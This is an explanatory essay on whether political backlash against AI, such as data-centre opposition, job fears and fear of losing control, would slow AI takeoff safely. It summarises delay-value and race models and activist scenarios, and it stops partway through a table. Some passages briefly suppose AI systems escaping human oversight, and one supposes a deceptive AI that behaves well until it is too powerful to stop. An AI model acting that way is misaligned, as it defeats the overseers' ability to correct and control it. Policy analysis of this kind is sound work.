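# Would political backlash against AI slow its takeoff safely or make it more chaotic?

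## What a brake on AI takeoff would have to do

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, partly because AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Political backlash against AI is organised public resistance through votes, protests, lawsuits, local refusals of building projects or pressure for new laws. In 2026, AI systems took over a growing share of the work inside the companies that build them, and opposition to AI data centres became an issue in the US midterm elections in November. People who worry about takeoff disagree on whether the backlash helps. Some hope it will allow more time for safety research and for governments to set up oversight. Others expect it to come too late or to target the wrong things, and some fear hurried crackdowns, or that governments will override local limits to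 stay ahead of foreign competitors.

The hopeful view depends on capability restraint, which means deliberately slowing, steering or stopping frontier development so that safety work can keep up. Frontier development is the research and training that produce the most capable models, not their sale or use. Much of the public anger about AI is instead about data centers and the adoption of AI products in workplaces.

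### Takeoff and its inputs

Forecasters usually measure takeoff between milestones. The nonprofit AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) tracks progress from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. That progress depends on chips, better algorithms, human researchers and, increasingly, the labour of AI systems.

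Effective compute is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third as much computing as the year before to reach the same result. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which the paper rounds down to ten.

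If refusing data centres stopped all growth in hardware but left algorithms untouched, effective compute would still triple every year. Algorithmic progress might also slow, since researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the evidence is thin. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote the fullest recent review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They report that the limited data suggest software alone could not produce runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that fast.

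AI takeoff differs from ordinary fast progress because AI systems supply the research labour. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These systems would improve AI software, which would in turn provide more and better AI researchers. Software improvements can be used in further research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

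Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Researchers measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. After full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above it. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half. Both conditions are far from certain, and the estimates rest on limited historical data. As of September 2026, the productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed to start the loop, though the group thought newer systems were probably approaching it.

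Whether a law can slow takeoff depends partly on how fast takeoff happens. Suppose takeoff began at the end of 2026 and a legislature then needed two years to turn a proposal into an enforceable rule. The AI Futures Project estimates that a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half, so it would be over in mid-2028, six months before the rule took effect. The same group has proposed deliberately delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The rule would then be in force for more than a decade before superintelligence arrived. Even smooth progress can leave little time. In the economic model that *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

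### Where the question came from

The idea that people might deliberately stop an AI takeoff predates the systems that now make one plausible. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out a formal argument for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, and lists "defeaters" that could prevent it. Some are circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational: people may stop wanting to build such machines, or someone may prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thought the motivational defeaters were the most likely, but he did not think it obvious that prevention would succeed indefinitely.

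For years, people worried about extinction from AI mostly set aside the question of whether to try to slow it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that they had dismissed the idea too quickly. Grace uses "slowing" to cover a general fall in funding, a shift of effort towards less dangerous work, and a halt to whole categories of research until there is strong confidence in their safety. Societies have held back valuable technologies before, including human cloning and early recombinant DNA research, where the scientists themselves organised a moratorium. Grace argued that even a delay of a year or two could be worth a great deal, because safety research continues, relations between states change, and public opinion can shift fast enough to win further delay. Grace concluded that slowing AI was probably a good idea and certainly deserved thought.

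By 2026, research from a leading AI developer had addressed the subject. Genewein and colleagues list "deliberate slowdown" among seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence, along with others such as a shortage of training data. They treat backlash, accidents, regulation and slowdown as affecting one another. A visible accident can harden public opinion, which can lead to licences, mandatory tests and incident reports, and those reports may then make the public aware of more accidents. They suggest that a large accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically or legally impossible while it remained technically feasible. Such an incident, harmful or alarming but short of catastrophe, is often called a warning shot. They also note that economic and military rivalry may override the pressure to slow down, and they leave the strength of each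 force as an open research question.

### Three sources of backlash

Public hostility to AI has several sources, which lead to different demands. The most visible source is the local effects of data centres. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% of respondents to a March 2026 survey opposed a data centre near them. When Gallup later asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned excessive use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills and other economic costs. Worries about AI itself accounted for most of the remaining opposition. People who object to noise or higher electricity bills may be satisfied if the developer builds elsewhere.

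Fear of job losses is about the use of AI at work. *The Coming AI Backlash*, by McGuire at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that even short-term job losses will provoke a political reaction. People can fear job losses before they happen. Platformer (2026) called this fear a primary anxiety behind opposition to data centres when US unemployment was steady at 4.3%. The obvious remedies are income support, retraining, taxes on AI profits or limits on automation. These would affect frontier development mainly through the revenue that funds it.

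Fear of losing control of AI is the only one of the three aimed specifically at the most capable models. To researchers, it means that systems more capable than humans could escape human oversight. The public's version is vaguer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), governors said people associate AI with surveillance and fakery, and worry about it starting wars or ruling over them. This fear leads more naturally than the other two to demands for safety tests before release, licences for developers or caps on training.

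Commentators disagree about how far opposition to data centres is separate from concern about AI. Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, argued that sceptics of data centres worry about local impacts and not about AI, while Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) presented the same disputes as a contest between democratic institutions and the owners of AI infrastructure. Some evidence suggests that the two attitudes move separately. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), opposition to nearby data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. But the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found that close to 80% of both supporters and opponents took five factors into account,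 including AI development. People can easily agree that a listed factor matters, though, and when opponents used their own words, they wrote mostly about water, resources and the environment.

### From public feeling to safety

For backlash to make takeoff safer, public feeling has to become a political demand, and that demand has to become a rule. The rule must restrict an input that frontier development needs. The restriction must slow that development, and the slower pace must leave the world better protected. The effect can weaken or disappear at any of these steps.

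If a county's residents oppose a planned data centre, they may press the council into passing a one-year moratorium. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, counted 603 local restrictions, including moratoriums like this one, up to October 2026. A higher authority could then cancel or bypass the moratorium through an override. If the moratorium stands, it restricts chips at only one site, and the total supply hardly changes when the developer builds in another state. If so many counties refuse that the company runs short of chips, it has to divide fewer among paying customers, research on stronger models and safety research. It may ration its customers first and continue frontier development as before. It may also cut safety research along with everything else, so that the models arrive later but with no more protection than they would have had.

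A rule that directly limits the training of large models would skip several of these steps. It would need a different kind of demand, from voters who care about frontier development itself or from officials willing to act on their behalf.

### Five tests

To slow AI takeoff, political resistance would first have to affect frontier development. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that a focus on data centres obscures larger matters, above all the concentrated power of AI companies. Grace is less worried about poorly aimed resistance, arguing that people who only want to slow a broad field need little understanding of it, because clumsy rules and general dislike slow things down every day. That is plausible for a field that depends on many permits and much goodwill, but less convincing for research that AI systems carry out inside a company,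 on chips already installed.

The second requirement is timing. Some delays come after the point of no return, when governments can no longer restrain AI development. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, and conclude that governments must prepare them in advance. A brake can also come too early. If safety research works best on systems close to the dangerous ones, and a country can delay development for only a limited time, it may do better to save that delay for later. Grace records this argument and finds it plausible but unproven.

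Even a well-timed delay has to be used to improve safety, which is the third test. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a single AI developer, distinguishes two kinds of pause. In one, the developer uses all its computing power to serve customers and learns nothing new about safety. In the other, it moves computing power from capability research to safety research. Pauses of equal length delay the next model equally, but only the second kind adds protection. How much it adds depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

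The fourth is whether the restraint covers rivals. Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, and they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Grace replies that this assumes a plain arms race, in which weapons cost each player one unit and the better-armed player takes ten from the other, so building is always the better choice. If there is also a 50% chance that building by either player destroys everything both have, each does best to build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back. Grace made up the numbers, and with a low enough chance of disaster, building is always the better choice again. But the example shows that the case for racing depends on how dangerous the technology is and on what each side expects the other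 to do.

Finally, a brake would have to be orderly, meaning that companies and governments can predict when it will apply, adjust it as evidence comes in, and lift it without a sudden jump in AI progress. McGuire warns that the longer governments put off serious policy, the likelier they are to end up with "a hastily designed reaction to a crisis", too weak to protect the public and still damaging to the country that adopts it. Governments could also abuse powers to slow research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that holds back every company except one it favours. Ending a pause can also be dangerous because of overhang, the potential progress that builds up unused while the pause lasts. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months whether or not the developer is advancing its models. After a year's halt, the developer would have four times as much, and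 if it returned to its old division of work, its capability research would run twice as fast as on the day it stopped.

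## Models of what delay is worth and when rivals would match it

Delaying superintelligence does harm even if every developer complies. People go on dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and the world stays exposed to wars and pandemics that it might prevent. Some models weigh that harm against the safety that could be gained from extra time. Others represent AI development as a game between two countries to find when each would do best to hold back. Both kinds mostly describe a well-run slowdown, so they show what a political backlash would have to produce to help.

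### The break-even rate

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, briefly calculates when another year of delay is worth having. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person's yearly risk of death is about 0.75%. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1% yearly risk, or roughly 10% over a century, of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) from causes other than AI. The calculation favours haste by assuming that a safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks.

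A year of delay then lowers a person's chance of survival by at most 0.75 percentage points, and civilisation's by at most 0.1 points. The delay is worthwhile if the risk of disaster from superintelligence itself falls by more than that during the year. Carlsmith estimates that the risk must fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, and thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

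On this reasoning, how fast AI risk falls matters more than how large it is. Assuming someone will eventually build superintelligence, waiting only adds other dangers if the risk is 30% and nothing can reduce it. If the risk is 5% and falls by a percentage point a year, waiting is worthwhile. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with people who would keep restrictions until researchers had something like a formal proof of safety. Long before then, the yearly drop in risk might be too small to justify the wait.

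Suppose that building superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that developers wait three years. In one case, safety research cuts the risk by two points a year, to 14%. In the other, research stalls and the risk stays at 20%. With Carlsmith's background risks, the chances of surviving to see a safe superintelligence are:

| | Build now | Wait three years, risk falls 2 points a year | Wait three years, research stalls |
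|---|---|---|---|
| A person alive today | 80% | 84.1% | 78.2% |
| Civilisation | 80% | 85.7% | 79.8% |

The productive delay raises a person's chances by about four percentage points, and the stalled one lowers them by nearly two. The stalled delay lowers civilisation's chances by only about a quarter of a point, so someone who cares mainly about future generations risks little by waiting, even if the research makes no progress. A protest movement could bring about either delay, because voters and legislators can decide how long a halt lasts but not what researchers discover during it.

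The background risks may also change during a slowdown. Carlsmith expects that AI could make engineered pandemics more likely in that period, which would make waiting more dangerous. But AI tools well short of superintelligence might also help to prevent such disasters.

### Why Bostrom favours shorter delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. He argues that for them, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. An average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Building it now rather than never would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%.

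The more useful version of the model allows people to wait while safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. The best wait, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to build at once.

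With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives no wait if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the delay. The wait is about nine years if research removes 10% a year. It falls to four years at 50% and less than two years at 90%, because faster research makes further waiting unnecessary sooner.

Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. Researchers would learn fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when they can examine it directly and use it in their work. After a year or so, the easy discoveries would run out. In this version, the best plan often includes a pause of months or a few years between building the system and fully deploying it. In many cases it also includes moving faster until the system is built, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

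Bostrom and Carlsmith differ partly over whose interests count. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, for whom the main downside of waiting is the 0.1% yearly risk to civilisation. Bostrom leaves them out, but in an online reply to a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he declined to endorse leaving them out as a complete moral view. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that people who value only their own survival should accept bigger gambles than is rational for humanity as a whole. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

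Bostrom and Carlsmith also use different death rates. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1 in 40 risk of death each year, or 2.5%, which is more than three times Carlsmith's figure. Carlsmith considers this too high but has not fully traced the difference. A likely explanation is that the world's population is young, so relatively few people now alive will die in the next several years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year.

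Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on the death rate. At 2.5% a year, the productive three-year delay in the table would leave a person with a 79.7% chance, slightly worse than building now. In Bostrom's formula, a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting about eight months if the death rate is 2.5%, and about eleven years if it is 0.75%. The eleven-year figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

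Bostrom's fuller model is less sensitive to this assumption. Even with a far lower death rate, the best pauses lengthened only moderately, because most of the safety gains came early and the model gave less weight to benefits in the distant future. The case for short pauses therefore depends heavily on whether safety research slows soon after researchers gain access to the dangerous system.

### Early and late pauses

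In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, a month's pause is worthwhile at the start of the takeoff but does more harm than good by month 16. The scenario has an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates the value of a month's pause as the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of keeping the current AI model in use for another month. At the start, a month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger, and waiting adds almost no risk because the first AI model is fairly safe. By month 16, the AI model in use has become dangerous, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

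That scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons carry over fully to stronger systems. Gan also tried a case in which research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, but half of what researchers learn at the start goes out of date. The best time to start a year-long pause then moved to about month nine, though waiting until then lowered the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 30% for pausing at once to 27%.

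In Gan's scenario, pausing somewhat too early is only slightly worse than pausing at the best time, provided the developer uses the pause for safety work. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes backlash will help, since public anger does not arrive at the best moment for research. But the scenario's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, and the model leaves out the political drawbacks of acting early. Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they need more.

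### The case that a pause backfires

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a realistic pause in AI development would make catastrophe more likely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had recently called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Belrose said governments were unlikely to adopt an ideal pause, which would cover every country and end gradually.

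Belrose's first concern was alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers make progress by trying ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have confined them to systems no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before such systems existed, researchers relied on theory and small experiments, and Belrose thought most of this work had achieved little.

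A pause could also make takeoff faster once it ended, because manufacturers could keep improving chips during a ban on training larger models, creating an overhang. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause. If the ban then ended suddenly, developers could skip several generations of AI that would otherwise have arrived one at a time. Researchers would lose the chance to study each generation and use it to check the next.

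Better algorithms would add to the jump. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which amounts to an eightfold improvement over two years. If chips also improved at Belrose's rate, each dollar would buy about 14 times as much effective compute when the pause ended. The jump would be smaller if a shortage of chips for experiments slowed algorithmic progress, and larger if AI systems that automate research sped it up.

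Belrose's remaining objection was that a pause would drive development elsewhere. Researchers who cared least about safety might leave for countries that had not paused, or work secretly at home using computers abroad. By Carlsmith's figures, if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth would need about four and a half. As the rival got closer, pressure to end the pause would grow, and a hurried ending would release the overhang all at once.

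The severity of the overhang depends on what a policy stops and how it ends. A ban on training lets chips accumulate, while a freeze on building data centres would hold back some of that hardware. To avoid a single pause followed by a free-for-all, as Carlsmith suggests, regulators could set safety requirements for each new level of capability and tighten limits on computing power as algorithms improve. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could make such limits work for at least a few years, since a small number of companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Secret research on algorithms is much harder to detect, which makes a pause of several decades doubtful.

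Gan found a case in which overhang even reduces danger. In it, the developer pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and learns nothing about safety. Its computing power grows in the meantime, so it later moves faster through the stages at which merely using the AI model is dangerous. In the main scenario, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, but a year-long pause that starts after about month 13 raises it. The result also assumes that each gain in capability is equally dangerous whether developers make it quickly or slowly. Belrose argues that fast gains are more dangerous because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes. If that is right, the benefit could disappear.

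No government imposed the pause that Belrose opposed, so the prediction is untested, but events have weakened two of its premises. First, a pause beginning now would leave safety researchers with systems far stronger than GPT-4, including some that can do part of the research themselves. This also supports part of Belrose's case, because a long pause in 2023 would have denied researchers those tools. Second, Belrose assumed that takeoff would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. AI is already speeding up AI research, so a fast takeoff no longer seems to require an overhang. The objection that development would move elsewhere is as strong as before, and it depends on what rivals would do.

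### A race in which each side copies the other

Carlsmith takes up Grace's point that a risk of destroying everyone can change whether racing is a rival's best choice. Many people assume that rivals will always race, and they usually model the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

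In Carlsmith's example, a country believes that humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%. To turn these risks into a game, suppose that a world order the country leads is worth 1, a shared order 0.75, an order its rival leads 0.5, and extinction 0. Suppose also that each side has an even chance of winning if both rush, and that the rival sees the situation the same way from its own side. Each country's expected score is then:

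| | The rival goes slowly | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The country goes slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| The country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If both go slowly, the country has a 90% chance of surviving in a shared order worth 0.75, and scores 0.675. If the country rushes alone, it has a 50% chance of leading the world, and scores 0.5. If only the rival rushes, the country has a 40% chance of living in an order worth 0.5, and scores 0.2. If both rush, it scores the average of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35.

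Each country therefore does best by copying the other. If the rival is going slowly, rushing lowers the country's score from 0.675 to 0.5. If the rival is rushing, rushing too raises it from 0.2 to 0.35. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both countries going slowly is a stable outcome, and so is both rushing. With these numbers, a country should go slowly if it thinks there is at least a 46% chance that the rival will do the same.

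Small changes restore the prisoner's dilemma. If the country thought its own project carried a 30% risk of extinction instead of 50%, rushing alone would be worth 0.7, slightly more than mutual restraint. Both sides would then rush whatever the other did, and each would score 0.45 instead of 0.675. The dilemma also returns if the countries value a shared order at less than about 0.56. Securitisation, treating AI as a matter of national survival, could push governments to value it that little.

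Carlsmith adds that a government might not believe in the danger. It would then rush regardless of what its rival did, and might have no interest in an agreement. Also, if each side announces that the other is bound to race, both will probably do so as a result.

In this game, a domestic backlash might convince the rival that a government will hold back, which would make it safer for the rival to do the same. But if the rival rushes anyway, a country whose voters have forced it to go slowly gets 0.2, the worst score in the table. How useful the backlash is therefore depends partly on whether foreign governments notice it, believe it will last, and share enough of the fear behind it.

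### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examined these choices in a more general model. They were answering critics who say a moratorium on superintelligence is against each country's interest because its rivals would continue. One such critic pointed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

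The model has two states, a leader and a laggard, and each either pauses or races. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses puts safety first and has no such risk if it still wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and less to the loser, depending on how much of the benefit the winner keeps. If control of superintelligence is lost, both states lose an amount *C*, which can be larger than the value of winning.

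The outcome also depends on the size of the leader's advantage and on uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. More uncertainty makes both an existing lead and a decision to race less decisive. For two equally strong states, the formulas in the appendix give the following values of *C* at which a state does better to pause:

| | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
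|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. Each state copies the other between 1.6 and 8.9, as in the game above, and they call this world Trust. Each state pauses whatever the other does beyond 8.9, in the world called Safe Harmony. The second and third rows show that states need less fear of catastrophe to cooperate when the loser keeps more or when racing is less likely to bring victory.

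A fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A country that is ahead in AI and whose public demands restraint could be in this position. Pausing would be rational for it, but it could not expect its rival to pause too.

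Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest and that the necessary conditions may be closer to being met than people commonly assume. The first claim follows from their model, but the second depends on how bad governments believe a loss of control would be, and the evidence for that is indirect. They cite the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed that November, and the creation of government safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. This evidence doesn't show whether any government's estimate of *C* is above or below 1.6.

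The model also defines a pause generously, since a state that pauses can still win and builds superintelligence with perfect safety. This is closer to a very cautious development programme than to a halt. A real moratorium might leave some danger in place and would delay the benefits. The 15% risk from racing is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The game is played only once, whereas real countries could watch each other and change course.

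Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single rational actor. A US government may sacrifice the country's long-term interest to win a presidential election. Backlash works through this kind of domestic politics, which the model leaves out. Voters could make a government value safety more, or make it promise a pause that it abandons after the next election.

### Starting, stopping and approving safe work

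Carlsmith's case for a delay of several years assumes that the delay covers every relevant developer, has few side effects, and starts and stops in response to evidence. A public movement may be strong enough to start a halt, but it is less clear that it would let the halt end once waiting did more harm than good.

Bostrom argues that officials who impose a moratorium for practical reasons are more likely to lift it at a sensible time. A moratorium is more likely to last too long or become permanent if it results from a broad movement that makes the very idea of superintelligence shameful. Leaders could also keep postponing the decision to lift a moratorium, because each time the date arrived, the danger would be immediate and the benefits distant.

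Even officials who wanted to follow the evidence would need a way to measure safety progress, because the pace of that progress could determine whether a policy is feasible. The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the risk of catastrophe that each company may create in a month, while keeping the total delay short enough to stay ahead of rivals. In Gan's scenario, which uses a similar limit, the most advanced AI model must become 57 times less dangerous within 30 months. Even if the developer used all its computing power for safety research, this would take at least 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. Voters may want both safe AI and a lead over rival countries, but nobody can yet tell whether any government could deliver both.

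A slowdown also needs a way to approve safe work. Carlsmith suggests that within one country, companies could submit evidence of safety to an independent regulator before each dangerous step. Aviation authorities already certify aircraft without building them. Companies could share their secrets with the regulator without revealing them to competitors. This is much harder between hostile countries. If American developers had to show their methods to an international body with Chinese staff, the US government would expect those methods to leak. Any leak could help secret projects catch up, which would shorten the time the pause could safely last.

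The approvals would have to cover safety research as well as new products. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do much of this research, which would require advanced models and large amounts of computing power during the slowdown. People who object to AI in general, or to the data centres that run it, may see little difference between that work and what they wanted to stop. Carlsmith concedes that a complete shutdown is simpler and may be closer to what many supporters of restraint want. But it could halt the alignment research that Carlsmith wants the extra time for.

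## Arguments and scenarios about how public anger becomes policy

Economic models can describe a useful slowdown, but they do not explain how public dislike of AI would cause one. Several writers have tried to trace the steps in essays and invented scenarios. They disagree most about how anger at AI products would affect AI research. People encounter AI as a product, at work or on their phones, while the danger that worries safety researchers comes from frontier development, which the public rarely sees. Anger at the products could cut off funding and talent for the research. It could also lead companies to keep their best systems to themselves and use them to build stronger ones.

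### Moral stigma

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that public disgust could slow AI more than even a strict legal moratorium. Two centuries of stories, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*, have prepared people to see AI as a threat, and Miller thought real events could trigger that fear. One possibility was unemployment among lawyers, programmers, accountants and other educated workers, who would have the time and skills to organise. Miller expected this to provoke a backlash within 5 to 20 years. Sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted killings could also provoke one.

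The rest of the argument depends on moral contagion, the tendency to shun anyone who deals with something evil. Researchers would leave AI because they are used to admiration and could earn well elsewhere in computing. Investors would sell, and a company such as Microsoft or Google might have to drop its AI work to protect its share price. Suppliers of chips, banking and legal services would refuse to serve AI developers. Laws would then pass more easily, as they did against chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s, and ordinary people would report anyone who broke them.

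Contagion is the weakest premise. Few people had any use for mustard gas or cloned babies, while AI companies have many customers. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about AI politics, points out in *Seductive Salience* (2026) that heavy use of AI has not improved its terrible approval ratings. People still use it despite those ratings, and if they keep paying for it, investors have little reason to leave.

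Losing researchers would also matter less as AI systems took over more of the research. The first to leave might be those who care most about public opinion and safety, and those who stayed might work less carefully. One reader of Miller's essay worried that people would realise AI threatened nearly every job only shortly before it could do those jobs, after which a strike would achieve nothing.

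### Unrest over automation

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo focus on a single grievance, mass job losses. They argue that these losses could push labour movements around the world to demand an enforceable ban on frontier research, either permanent or long enough for safety research to catch up.

Sterri and Skjelbred were responding to three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who had suggested that safety work might backfire, because if engineers prevent every small accident, the public never gets a warning and never supports a ban. The three proposed letting some accidents happen and using them to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is morally permissible or that it would work. A company can describe a small accident as a fault it has fixed, a very large accident may come too late, and a deceptive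 AI system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

Job losses are harder to explain away, and they affect unions, small businesses and many other people with no interest in AI safety. But the argument depends on automation being fast. When jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, others may blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments offer small concessions. Sudden job losses give workers in many countries the same complaint at the same time.

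Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that, in the short run, people who want a ban may have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI use or a universal basic income. They concede that this is "ethically dubious" and hard to organise, because workers would not trust a movement that had helped to put them out of work. Some people would have to speed up automation while others built the coalition against it, and the plan could collapse if the public found out.

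The strategy could also end badly if it worked. High unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power, which would be less likely to cooperate on a ban. Skilled people who are unemployed and resentful might use AI to cause harm. Sterri and Skjelbred say activists must allow enough automation to alarm workers, but not so much that it causes social chaos. They think there is plenty of room for this now because businesses have been slow to adopt AI.

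That slow adoption also weakens their answer to the most serious objection, that unrest would come after AI had already become dangerous. They reply that mass automation should come first because investors will not keep paying for larger models without evidence of profit, which forces companies to release products along the way. Yet they also observe that current models could already replace people in large parts of office work, and businesses have barely begun to use them for it. If adoption lags behind ability today, it will probably lag further once AI speeds up AI research. Investors may also be content with healthy sales to programmers and to companies that have not dismissed anyone.

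Some experimental evidence also casts doubt on whether the issue mobilises people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports that political messages about AI and jobs, tested in several countries, changed which policies people preferred but made them less willing to take political action.

### Governments that see the prize before the danger

Miller, Sterri and Skjelbred say little about how a government would weigh public anger against fear of a foreign rival. In 2025 the researcher Gideon Futerman made this question central to an argument about when a slowdown is possible. The argument depends on securitisation, which lets leaders justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Futerman described three routes to a slowdown.

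General worries about AI can lead to a slowdown even if people don't believe in superintelligence. Anger over jobs, deepfakes, fraud and children's safety grows until politicians think they can win votes by restraining AI companies. Heavier regulation and weaker government support then slow AI progress. This works only while governments mostly don't treat AI as a matter of national security, because governments that believe the nation is in danger often override strong domestic objections, as they did with civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Domestic objections sometimes win, though, as when economic complaints in parts of the United States defeated attempts to treat Covid as a security emergency. Futerman also doubted that a coalition built on these general worries would object to developing AI as strongly as to using it.

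In the existential-risk route, leaders come to see AI itself as the threat. Futerman thinks a mild version of this already happened when Britain set up its AI safety institute. A strong version could lead to a treaty with China and strict limits on companies that try to build superintelligence.

The national-security route starts from a country's own interests. Officials might conclude that racing to superintelligence would endanger the United States, because the system could escape control or a frightened rival would attack before the project was complete. They would then want a verified agreement, or a standoff in which each side threatens to sabotage the other's project. Futerman has argued for this reasoning elsewhere but calls it fragile. If officials think their own data centres are safe from attack, or suspect that China has hidden ones, the same concern for security is a reason to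 go faster.

Which routes are open depends on how "awake" the government is to advanced AI:

| What leaders believe | Routes that remain open | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
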